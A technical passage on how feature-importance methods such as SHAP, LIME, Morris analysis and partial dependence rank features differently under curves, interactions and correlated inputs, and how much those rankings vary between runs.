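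This happens because a uniformly distributed feature always has a mean absolute deviation of 25% of its range and a standard deviation of 29%. Other distributions have other ratios, but shifting or stretching a distribution doesn't change them. The four rankings of a linear model with independent features therefore agree if the features' distributions differ only in location and scale and, for Morris analysis, the analyst sets every range by the same rule. For example, a normal distribution has no minimum or maximum, so the analyst might use the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each feature.

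The rankings can disagree when the features' distributions have different shapes. In this example, features A and B both have a weight of 1. A is spread evenly from 0 to 10. B is 0 in 99% of rows and 40 in the other 1%, like the fever indicator in the section on SHAP.

| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (mean absolute deviation) | 2.5 | 0.79 | A |
| Partial dependence or LIME (standard deviation) | 2.89 | 3.98 | B |
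| Morris (full range) | 10 | 40 | B |

B rarely changes the output, but when it does, the change is four times the largest that A can produce. The standard deviation gives this rare, large change more weight than the mean absolute deviation does, and the range does not depend on how often it occurs. If the Morris analyst used the 5th and 95th percentiles instead, B's range would be zero and A would rank first.

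A explains more of the difference between two typical rows, and B explains the most extreme scores.

### A model with a curve and an interaction

A second model adds the two complications that a linear model lacks:

f = x₁ + 2x₂² + 3x₃x₄

All four inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so differences in scale or distribution can't affect the rankings. x₁ has a straight-line effect and x₂ has a U-shaped one. x₃ and x₄ affect the output only through their product, so by symmetry they always get the same score.

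| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ and x₄ (each) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, standard deviation | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0 | x₂, x₁, then x₃ and x₄ |
| SHAP, mean absolute attribution | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.375 | x₂, x₁, then x₃ and x₄ |
| Morris μ*, tiny steps | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | x₂, then x₃ and x₄, then x₁ |
| Morris μ*, standard four-level grid | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | x₃ and x₄, then x₂, x₁ |
| LIME slope, very narrow kernel | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | x₂, then x₃ and x₄, then x₁ |
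| LIME slope, very wide kernel | 1 | 0 | 0 | x₁, then the rest tied |

The Morris and LIME scores are per unit of x. Rescaling each input to run from 0 to 1 would double the Morris scores, and standardising would multiply the LIME slopes by 0.577, but neither would change the order.

The partial dependence curve for x₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1, and its standard deviation is 1/√3, or 0.577. The curve for x₂ is 2x₂² plus a constant. Its variance is 4 × (1/5 − 1/9) = 16/45, so its standard deviation is 0.596. The curves for x₃ and x₄ are flat, as they are for any product of independent inputs with mean zero. Ranking the features by the range of each curve instead would tie x₁ and x₂ at 2.

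SHAP starts from the average output, which is 2/3. The attributions are x₁ for the first input, 2x₂² − 2/3 for the second, and 1.5x₃x₄ for each of the other two, since SHAP splits their interaction equally between them. The absolute value of 3x₃x₄ averages 0.75, so the third and fourth inputs each get a mean absolute attribution of 0.375. If each got the whole 0.75, they would rank first.

The two inputs in the product can still rank first for a single prediction. When all four inputs equal 1, the output is 6 and the attributions are 1, 1.33, 1.5 and 1.5. The product is at its maximum there, but it is much smaller in most rows.

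With tiny steps, a feature's Morris score is the average absolute slope of the output with respect to that feature. The slopes for the four features are 1, 4x₂, 3x₄ and 3x₃. x₂ scores twice as high as x₁, although SHAP and partial dependence score the two almost equally. As x₂ goes from −1 to 1, the output falls by 2 and then rises by 2, while the same change in x₁ only raises it by 2. The Morris score for x₂ includes both the fall and the rise. SHAP and partial dependence measure how far the output is from its average, which is similar for the U-shaped curve of x₂ and the straight line of x₁.

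The standard grid reverses the order of x₂ and the interacting pair. Its levels are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and each step covers 4/3, so x₂ can only move between −1 and 1/3 or between −1/3 and 1. Both steps cross the minimum of 2x₂² at 0, so the fall and the rise partly cancel. In the first, 2x₂² goes from 2 to 2/9, a change of −1.78, and dividing by 4/3 gives −1.33. The second gives +1.33.

The scores for x₃ and x₄ rise because the grid gives extra weight to extreme values. The slope for x₃ is 3x₄, and the average absolute value of x₄ is 2/3 on the grid but only 1/2 when its values are spread evenly. Adding more levels would not restore the ranking found with tiny steps, because the usual step stays at half the range or more. As the number of levels grows, the scores approach 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 1.5 for x₃ and x₄.

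The LIME rows assume no penalty, no binning, unlimited perturbed samples, and an average of absolute slopes over cases distributed like the inputs. With a very narrow kernel, LIME finds the model's slope at each case, so the average matches Morris analysis with tiny steps. With a very wide kernel, LIME fits nearly the same straight line for every case, and the slopes for the U and the product approach zero because neither has an overall upward or downward trend.

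LIME's default binning gives another result. The average absolute coefficients are 0.667 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.059 each for x₃ and x₄, if we leave out the small ridge penalty and assume even sampling within each quartile. At the default kernel width, a sampled row whose x₄ is in a different quartile from that of the row being explained still gets 80% of the weight it would get if the quartiles matched, so the positive and negative effects of x₃ nearly cancel.

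SHAP and partial dependence rank the inputs in the same order here, although partial dependence gives a score of zero to two inputs that have nonzero SHAP scores. Both rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.78 with the standard Morris ranking.

### Splitting the variance instead of the prediction

In 2014 Art Owen applied Shapley's rule to the variance of a model's output. The value of a coalition of features is the variance they explain, which is the variance of the expected output given those features. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016) named these scores Shapley effects and proposed a sampling algorithm to make them practical to compute.

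Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate Owen's formula for independent inputs. Each main effect's variance goes to its own input, and each interaction's variance is split equally among the inputs that take part. In the example, the variances are 1/3 for x₁, 16/45 for 2x₂² and 1 for 3x₃x₄. The Shapley effects are therefore:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Total |
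|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect only | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0 | 0 | 0.689 |
| Shapley effect | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.689 |
| Main effect plus every interaction in full | 0.333 | 0.356 | 1 | 1 | 2.689 |

Only the Shapley effects add up to the output's variance, because the top row leaves out the interaction and the bottom row counts it twice. These two rows are the first-order and total Sobol' indices before division by the total variance. For independent inputs, a Shapley effect always lies between them, but the two bounds may be too far apart to determine a ranking. Here the bounds for x₃ are 0 and 1, so its Shapley effect could be above or below that of x₂.

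The Shapley effects put x₃ and x₄ first, while averaged SHAP values put them last, even though both methods use Shapley's rule and split the interaction equally. They disagree because SHAP halves the interaction in each prediction, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four. Each attribution of 1.5x₃x₄ has a variance of 0.25, so their variances add up to only half of the interaction's variance of 1. Scoring each feature separately misses the other half, which comes from the two attributions rising and falling together. Ranking by the variance of the SHAP values instead of their mean absolute size would therefore still put x₃ and x₄ last.

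An analyst who already has SHAP values can recover the missing part. For independent features, the Shapley effect equals the covariance between a feature's attribution and the prediction. For x₃, this is the average of 1.5x₃x₄ × 3x₃x₄, which is 4.5 × 1/9 = 0.5. Borgonovo and colleagues describe another link. SHAP applies Shapley's rule to the difference between a coalition's expected prediction and the overall average. Applying the rule to the square of that difference, then averaging the results over all rows, gives the Shapley effects.

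An additive model with independent features has no interactions to split, so each Shapley effect is the variance of that feature's own function, as Owen and Prieur show. If the analyst evaluates the partial dependence curve at the recorded values, this variance is the square of the feature's partial dependence score, so the two rankings always agree. Ranking by averaged SHAP values can still give a different order, as it does for A and B.

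Owen and Prieur also show that Shapley effects do not depend on the scale used to record a feature. Recording heart rate as a logarithm, and adjusting the model so that its predictions stay the same, leaves every Shapley effect unchanged. Averaged SHAP values and partial dependence scores computed at the recorded values also stay the same. But a LIME slope and μ* on the standard grid can change, because equal steps in heart rate are not equal steps in its logarithm.

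*Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) applies Shapley's rule to slopes. An input's score is its average squared slope plus half the sum of its cross terms with each other input. Each cross term is the absolute value of the average product of the two inputs' slopes. Duan and Ökten describe these terms as accounting for interactions, which seems wrong. In a linear model the cross terms equal |βᵢβⱼ| although nothing interacts, and in the example they are all zero although x₃ and x₄ interact strongly. The scores in the example are 1, 5.33, 3 and 3, which rank the inputs in the same order as Morris analysis with tiny steps.

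A result by Sobol' that Duan and Ökten cite helps explain why x₂ scores so highly on slope-based measures. If the output is linear in each input when the others are fixed, and the inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an input's average squared slope is exactly 12 times the output variance that involves it. This holds for x₃, which has an average squared slope of 12 and a variance of 1. But x₂ has a curved effect, and its average squared slope is 21.3, five times what the rule would give for its variance of 0.356.

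### How each score weights main effects and interactions

The same reasoning applies to any model with independent features. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a model into a constant, one main effect per feature, one interaction per pair, one per group of three, and so on:

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect fᵢ is the expected output when only xᵢ is known, minus f₀, which is the centred partial dependence curve. The interaction fᵢⱼ is the expected output when only xᵢ and xⱼ are known, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Higher-order interactions follow the same pattern. If the features are independent, every part except the constant averages zero and no two parts are correlated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

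The model in the example splits into f₀ = 2/3, the main effects x₁ and 2x₂² − 2/3, and the interaction 3x₃x₄. The scores differ in how much of each part they include and in what they measure about it:

| Score for feature i | Main effect | Interaction of two | Interaction of three | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1 | 0 | 0 | Spread |
| SHAP | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Average size |
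| Shapley effect | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Variance, split after squaring |
| Average spread of ICE curves | 1 | 1 | 1 | Spread along each row's curve |
| Morris, or LIME with a narrow kernel | 1 | 1 | 1 | Steepness |
| LIME with a very wide kernel | Only its straight-line trend | 0 | 0 | Steepness |

An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one row changes as one feature varies. The average standard deviation of these curves is 0.577 for x₁, 0.596 for x₂ and 0.866 for both x₃ and x₄. These scores use the same measure of spread as the partial dependence scores but include the interaction in full, and this difference alone moves x₃ and x₄ from last place to first.

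*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) builds a general classification on this idea. A "pure" effect excludes interactions, a "partial" effect splits them among the features by Shapley's rule, and a "full" effect includes them completely. Partial dependence is pure, SHAP is partial and ICE is full. The analyst also chooses how to fill in absent features, and whether to explain a single prediction, the variance of the output or the model's accuracy. A pure or full effect requires the values of only two coalitions, while an exact partial effect requires all 2ⁿ coalitions of the n features.

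Fumagalli and colleagues show that this choice can change both the size and the sign of an attribution. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. It lowered the score on its own, but together with "bad" or "enjoyable" it raised the score.

The framework covers LIME only partly, because LIME weights rows by distance. The slope of a part also differs from the part itself, which is a difficulty for Morris analysis too. Morris analysis includes interactions in full, as ICE does, but on the standard grid it scores x₂ 33% higher than x₁, while ICE scores them nearly equally.

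*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two explanations fill in absent features the same way and explain the same quantity, any difference between them comes from interactions. Its method therefore divides the data into regions where interactions are weak. In the example, if an analyst separated rows with positive x₄ from rows with negative x₄, the partial dependence curve for x₃ would have a slope of 1.5 in one half and −1.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.866 in each.

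The theorem covers the explanations but not the rankings computed from them. Features A and B have no interaction, and their SHAP values equal their centred partial dependence curves in every row. The rankings still disagree because the SHAP ranking uses the mean absolute value and the partial dependence ranking uses the standard deviation. Splitting the data to weaken interactions would not remove this disagreement.

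### Main effects and SHAP on real data

Functional ANOVA is harder to define when features depend on each other, because the parts become correlated. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) use a weaker condition from earlier work, which requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of the same features. An interaction then contains nothing a main effect could express. They derive an explicit formula for the parts when the inputs are continuous and bounded and no combination of values is impossible or extremely rare. They estimate the parts by regression, using only the model's outputs on a sample of rows.

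The paper compares two global rankings on five public datasets, one based on the estimated main effects and the other on SHAP values. Both use the mean absolute value, so the choice of summary can't cause a disagreement. The Spearman correlations are:

| Dataset | Boosted trees, TreeSHAP | Neural network, KernelSHAP | Neural network, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 0.762 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
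| California Housing | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Census Income | 0.886 | 0.974 | 0.969 |
| Electrical Grid | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.895 |
| Pima Indian Diabetes | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Mean | 0.913 | 0.934 | 0.930 |

DeepSHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks. The correlations were high largely because the models were close to additive. For Census Income, main effects alone reproduced 91% of the variance in the boosted trees' predictions and 94% in the neural network's. For the other four datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions together reproduced at least 85%.

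One feature accounts for the lowest correlation, which is for the boosted trees on Bike Sharing. Its share of the total importance is 1.5% by main effects and 9.9% by SHAP, which moves it from seventh place to third. The other seven features keep the same relative order. If the columns follow the order in which Ferrere and colleagues list them, this feature is the day of the week. An interaction with the hour could then explain the difference, since working days have rush hours and weekends do not. The day would affect the timing of rides much more than their total number.

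The lower correlations for the neural network on Electrical Grid matter less because the 12 features fall into three groups of four, and the rankings differ only in how they order features within a group, where scores are similar.

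## Correlated features

The exact scores in the last section assumed independent features. Real features are often correlated, which causes two problems. Changing one feature while holding a correlated one fixed creates inputs that never occur, so a ranking may depend on model outputs that nobody has tested. Also, when two features carry the same information, the trained model may rely on either one, so no explanation can recover a unique order.

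### Inputs that never occur

Suppose a stress model receives a wearer's mean heart rate and the mean interval between heartbeats. At 60 beats per minute the interval is about 1,000 milliseconds, and at 120 it is about 500. Nobody has a heart rate of 120 and an interval of 1,000, but all four methods produce such rows:

- **Marginal SHAP** mixes the explained minute with background rows. In permutation sampling, an average of one query in three takes heart rate from one source and the interval from the other.
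- **LIME**, with binning on, picks each feature's quartile separately. Each heart rate quartile goes with only one interval quartile, so about three-quarters of the rows are impossible or nearly so.
- **Morris analysis** combines the levels of the two inputs freely. On a four-level grid, each heart rate matches at most one of the four intervals, so at least 12 of the 16 combinations are impossible.
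- **Partial dependence** leaves the interval unchanged when it overwrites heart rate, so at a grid value of 120 only rows recorded near 120 stay plausible.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They also simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features and trained random forests and neural networks on it. When two features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order because it extrapolated correctly.

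A smaller simulation shows why forests fail. The outcome depended only on x₁, which had a correlation of 0.9 with x₂. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they depended on both. A tree has no training rows there, so it predicts the average of rows from a neighbouring region, where both features may be high or both low. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into those corners, which makes x₂ look important.

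Hooker and Mentch found that partial dependence also overemphasises correlated features, and Flora and colleagues found that its rankings differed most from those of other methods where correlation was strong. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP has the same weakness because it uses the same operations as partial dependence. Someone can also deliberately manipulate an explanation that relies on unrealistic inputs to make it misleading.

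### Two sensors for one signal

Now suppose the model receives heart rate from both a chest strap and a wrist sensor, and the two almost always agree. These three models make almost the same predictions:

- score = 5 + 0.5 × chest
- score = 5 + 0.5 × wrist
- score = 5 + 0.25 × chest + 0.25 × wrist

The data can't show which model is right, so something arbitrary, such as a random seed, may determine which one training produces. Suppose it produces the first. Both sensors have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 14, and both read 100 this minute. The score is 55, 15 points above its average of 40.

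| Method | Chest strap | Wrist sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, this minute | 15 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP, this minute | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Partial dependence, standard deviation | 7 | 0 |
| LIME, standardised without binning | 7 | 0 |
| Morris μ*, range 40 to 200 | 80 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP splits the credit between the two sensors because either reading can be worked out from the other. Learning only the wrist reading raises the expected score from 40 to 55, and learning the chest reading afterwards adds nothing. Whichever sensor comes first gets all 15 points, so each gets 7.5 when averaged over the two orders. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the same case with two identical yes/no features.

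If training had produced the second model, the two columns would swap, except for the conditional SHAP values, which stay the same only if the sensors agree perfectly. If the readings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, conditional SHAP gives 8.25 points to the sensor the model uses and 6.75 to the other, so its ranking also depends on which model training produced.

### True to the model or true to the data

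Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is correct. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as the wearer's pulse, from the number that the program receives as input. Features in the world may influence each other or share a cause, but in the program the inputs cause the output, and an analyst can set one input without changing the rest. By the rules of causal inference, the expected output after setting some inputs is then the marginal average. On this view, giving the wrist sensor 7.5 points is a mistake, because no change to its reading could alter the score. They therefore object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

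Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried to make v, the value of a coalition of features, the best guess at the model's output for someone who knows only those features. The conditional average is the best guess in the sense that it minimises the expected squared error. Someone who knows that the wrist sensor reads 100 should expect a score of 55, but the marginal average is still 40. The conditional average also avoids rows with impossible combinations of feature values.

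The choice between conditional and marginal SHAP can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues used both to explain a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted probability most under conditional SHAP lowered it most under marginal SHAP. In a simulation with ten skewed features, standard KernelSHAP had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best conditional estimator. However, they measured error against the exact conditional values, so the errors show how far apart the two versions are but don't show which is right.

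Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, which calls for an explanation that is true to the model, as marginal SHAP is. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their averages, one at a time, in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used marginal SHAP for the order than when they used conditional SHAP. This was nearly guaranteed, since in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

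Biologists looking for genes that affect a drug response care more about the genes than about any particular model. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it also gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped.

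In one test, conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not use it. This effect could reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out. But including body mass index in the explanation also lowered the other features' scores, even though the model had not changed.

The marginal version seems the better choice for ranking what drives a given model's output, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most uses of explainable AI. However, its ranking can be poor if the model behaves badly on unrealistic rows. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes another option, Shapley Flow, for analysts who know how their features influence each other. It assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to the features.

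### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a theorem about cases like the two sensors. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
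- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first feature scores higher and another in which the second does. This assumption holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping their roles in any model gives another model that predicts equally well.

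A complete ranking must put one sensor first, say the chest strap. A stable ranking must then put the chest strap first for every model, including the one that uses only the wrist sensor. But a ranking faithful to that model must put the wrist sensor first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. This proof doesn't depend on how the scores were computed, so it applies to SHAP, LIME, Morris analysis and partial dependence.

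An analyst who gives up stability can report the deployed model's ranking and accept that retraining may reverse it. Giving up faithfulness means using one fixed order for all models, which for interchangeable features is wrong for half of them. Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness. They average SHAP scores over 25 or more models trained with different seeds, and report a tie when the difference between two features is small compared with its sampling error. This requires extra training, and the averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not match the deployed model.

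Under the definition above, a ranking must place the chest strap higher to be faithful to the first model and lower to be faithful to the second. A stable ranking cannot do both, even if it gives up completeness and allows ties. Ties solve the problem only if "faithful" means that the ranking never contradicts a model's order.

Caraker and colleagues also prove that the theorem applies to conditional SHAP when two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. It is less clear how much the effects must differ for the features' order to become stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the effects, the order flips 48% of the time in one of their simulations and never flips in another.

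### An impossibility theorem about a single model

An earlier theorem has a similar name but concerns a different problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can tell how the output responds to small changes in that feature. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that are both "complete", meaning the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and "linear", meaning each feature's attribution in an additive model depends only on that feature's term in the model.

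Suppose a model's score depends only on heart rate and averages 40. At 100 beats per minute the score is 60, so the SHAP value is +20. The score could be either rising or falling at 100 with these same numbers, because changing the model far from 100 can produce any average. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the explained case. A test based on the attribution therefore can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether the score is rising or falling.

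The guarantee covers the worst case, but experiments on real data gave similar results. SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise a neural network's output. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The paper recommends querying the model directly at the changed values.

| | Caraker and colleagues | Bilodeau and colleagues |
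|---|---|---|
| Models involved | Several that training could produce | One trained model |
| Correlated features needed | Yes | No |
| Meaning of "complete" | Every pair of features has an order | Attributions add up to the prediction minus the average |
| What is impossible | One ranking that suits every model | A guarantee of inferring local behaviour from the attribution |
| Methods affected | Any method that scores features | SHAP and others that are complete and linear |

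Caraker and colleagues summarise the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is wrong, since SHAP has both properties.

### Remedies and their costs

**Grouping features** deals with both problems. In the sensor example, the two heart rate readings together get 15 points under all three models, with both marginal and conditional SHAP. Aas and colleagues cluster features by rank correlation and add up the SHAP values in each cluster. *groupShapley* (2021) computes Shapley values for the groups directly. With marginal averaging, computing group values directly is safer than adding up individual values afterwards, because the software never separates the features in a group.

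Owen values still give each feature a score, but they average over only those orders of arrival in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. In a pass of permutation sampling with ten features, between three and four of the 11 queries, on average, include one feature of a given pair without the other. If the pair forms a group, only one query does. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) analyses this family of explanations. With marginal averaging, though, the chest strap still gets 15 points and the wrist sensor none, so only the group's total does not depend on which sensor the model relies on after training.

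The main drawback of grouping is that it doesn't reliably rank the features within a group. The analyst must also decide how much correlation justifies a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) still gives theoretical support for grouping. It proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In Morris analysis, grouping does not prevent rows with impossible combinations of values, because each input in a group still starts from its own randomly chosen level.

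**Conditional sampling** requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. Aas and colleagues got their best results by combining two approaches. When up to three features were known, they gave more weight to training rows with similar values. When more were known, few rows were similar enough, so they assumed a normal distribution. Estimating the conditional values can be slow, and took Chen and colleagues six hours on a laptop in the gene experiment. They got similar results in seconds by using marginal SHAP and replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes.

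Other importance measures can also use conditional sampling, but this may make both duplicates look unimportant. If the chest and wrist readings have a correlation of 0.95, a chest reading redrawn given the wrist reading will be close to the original. The chest strap then accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the model's score, even though the model uses nothing else, and the wrist sensor accounts for none. If the model also used a minor feature that no other feature duplicates, both sensors could rank below it.

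**Accumulated local effects** avoid most impossible rows because the method moves each feature's value only to the ends of the interval it is already in. If heart rate runs from 40 to 200 and the analyst uses 20 equal intervals, no reading moves by more than 8 beats per minute. That can still be too far if two sensors never differ by more than 2. Narrower intervals reduce the movement but leave fewer rows in each, which makes the curve noisier. The method also doesn't correct for the arbitrary weights a model can give correlated features, so the wrist sensor gets a flat curve if the model uses only the chest strap.

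**Splitting the data** can help when a feature with only a few values causes the correlation. Herbinger and colleagues give an example in which x₃ is either −1 or 1 and x₄ varies around x₃. Among the rows where x₃ is 1, x₄ no longer depends on x₃, so marginal and conditional explanations of x₄ agree. Each subset then has its own feature ranking, based on fewer rows.

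## How much LIME and SHAP change when they are run again

Running the same method twice on the same prediction can produce two different feature rankings. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists three ways to test for this: change the input slightly, change the model, or change the method's settings. Rankings often differ even without these changes, because LIME and most versions of SHAP draw random samples that vary with the random seed.

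| Source of change | LIME | KernelSHAP | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | New perturbed rows | New coalitions, unless it uses them all | None |
| Settings | Kernel width, binning, number of rows | Background data, number of coalitions | Version of the algorithm, background data if it uses any |
| Small change to the explained case | New weights, possibly a new bin | Follows the model's outputs | Follows the model's outputs, which jump at split points |
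| Retrained or different model | New outputs to fit | New outputs to divide | New trees |

Partial dependence does not vary with the random seed if it averages over every row of data. Morris rankings vary with the random trajectories, and the section on sensor and physiological models gives an example from the Pulse simulator.

### Sampling error in LIME

With binning off, the typical error of a LIME coefficient is roughly

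standard error ≈ spread of the residuals / (spread of the feature × √number of rows)

The residuals are the part of the model's output that the linear surrogate does not reproduce. Only rows that get substantial weight from the kernel matter.

Suppose the residuals in LIME's regression have a standard deviation of 5 points, the feature is standardised, and the kernel is wide enough that nearly all 5,000 rows count. The standard error of the slope is 5/√5,000, or 0.07, so a feature with a slope of 7 will practically always outrank one with a slope of 6. With a narrow kernel, perhaps only 50 rows count. Among those rows, the feature's standard deviation might be 0.3 and that of the residuals might fall to 2 points. The standard error is then about 0.94, and the two features are ranked in the wrong order in about 23% of runs if their errors are independent.

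Using four times as many rows halves the error. Predicting how many rows are enough is harder. For versions of LIME that switch features on and off, *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of rows needed, which grows at least sixteenfold with each added feature. *What does LIME really see in images?* proves a bound that grows only with the seventh power of the number of features. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies either bound by about 160,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and LIME usually needs far fewer rows in practice.

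Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's choice of features varies between runs. They trained a random forest to recognise malignant breast tumours from 30 features, then used LIME to explain one case 100 times, with 1,000 perturbed rows per run. Each run reported five features, but only three appeared consistently.

LIME's results were much less consistent for a neural network that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from intensive-care records. The network received 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, which LIME treated as 600 features. Across 20 runs, pairs of runs agreed on the top feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another. LIME had only 1,000 rows to estimate 600 coefficients.

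Feature selection adds to the variation between runs. The lasso picks features one at a time, so when two are nearly tied, a small random difference determines which one enters the explanation.

### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP has a similar error when it uses only a sample of the possible coalitions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained one income prediction 250 times and split the error into bias, which remains after averaging many runs, and variance, which averaging removes. Almost all of the error was variance. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions, so here too four times as many samples halve the typical error. Covert and Lee proved this rate for a modified version of KernelSHAP and observed it for the original.

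They also found an improvement that takes little computation. Whenever the software samples a coalition, it also uses the complement, which contains the features that the coalition leaves out. Each feature is then included in exactly half of the sampled coalitions. On four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples as this paired version to reach the same accuracy, and about nine times as many on average.

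Covert and Lee suggest stopping sampling when the largest standard error falls below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. This limits the error relative to the range of values, but features with similar values can still be ranked in the wrong order. If the values run from −5 to +20, the 1% threshold is a standard error of 0.25. With independent errors of that size, two features with true values of 8.0 and 8.1 would be ranked in the wrong order in nearly 40% of runs.

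With ten or fewer features, the software can evaluate every coalition, and this error disappears. The values can still change if the analyst draws a new background sample.

### New background data

Suppose a stress score rises by 0.5 points per beat per minute, and recorded heart rates have a standard deviation of 14 beats per minute. The mean of 100 random background rows then has a standard error of 1.4 beats per minute, which gives heart rate's SHAP attribution a standard error of 0.7 points. With 1,000 rows, the attribution's standard error falls to 0.22 points. This variation comes from the random choice of background rows, so it remains even if the software calculates the attribution exactly for each background.

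This also applies to the version of TreeSHAP that uses background data. TreeSHAP itself adds no randomness. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran it ten times on the same input and got identical values.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much a ranking changes when the background data changes. They kept each model fixed and ran KernelSHAP with five random background samples of 100 rows each. For a neural network that predicted loan delinquency from ten features, the top feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% of runs.

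The attributions for the delinquency model changed little in size. Hwang and colleagues think the ranking was unstable because many attributions were close together, so small changes could reorder them. This can happen even when the model is confident. Only 6.7% of the borrowers were delinquent, so a confident prediction of low risk may be close to the average prediction, leaving only a small difference for SHAP to divide among the features.

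A larger background dataset makes SHAP values vary less between runs, but computing time rises in proportion to its size. In one case, explaining the predictions for 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

LIME's most important setting is the kernel width. Changing it reverses some rankings and also affects how much the coefficients vary between random seeds, since a wider kernel makes them steadier but less local. *OptiLIME* (2020) proposes choosing the most stable explanation that still fits the model well enough, as measured by local R².

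### Small changes to the explained case

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measured this with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change:

L(x) = largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ close to x

E(x) is the list of attributions for x, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a difference between two lists. A high L means that some nearby input has a very different explanation.

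Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations for a linear classifier with two features, but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. When explaining random forests, they searched for the nearby input that changed the explanation most, and found pairs of almost identical Boston neighbourhoods with considerably different explanations. In tests on handwritten digits, LIME was especially sensitive to small changes in the input.

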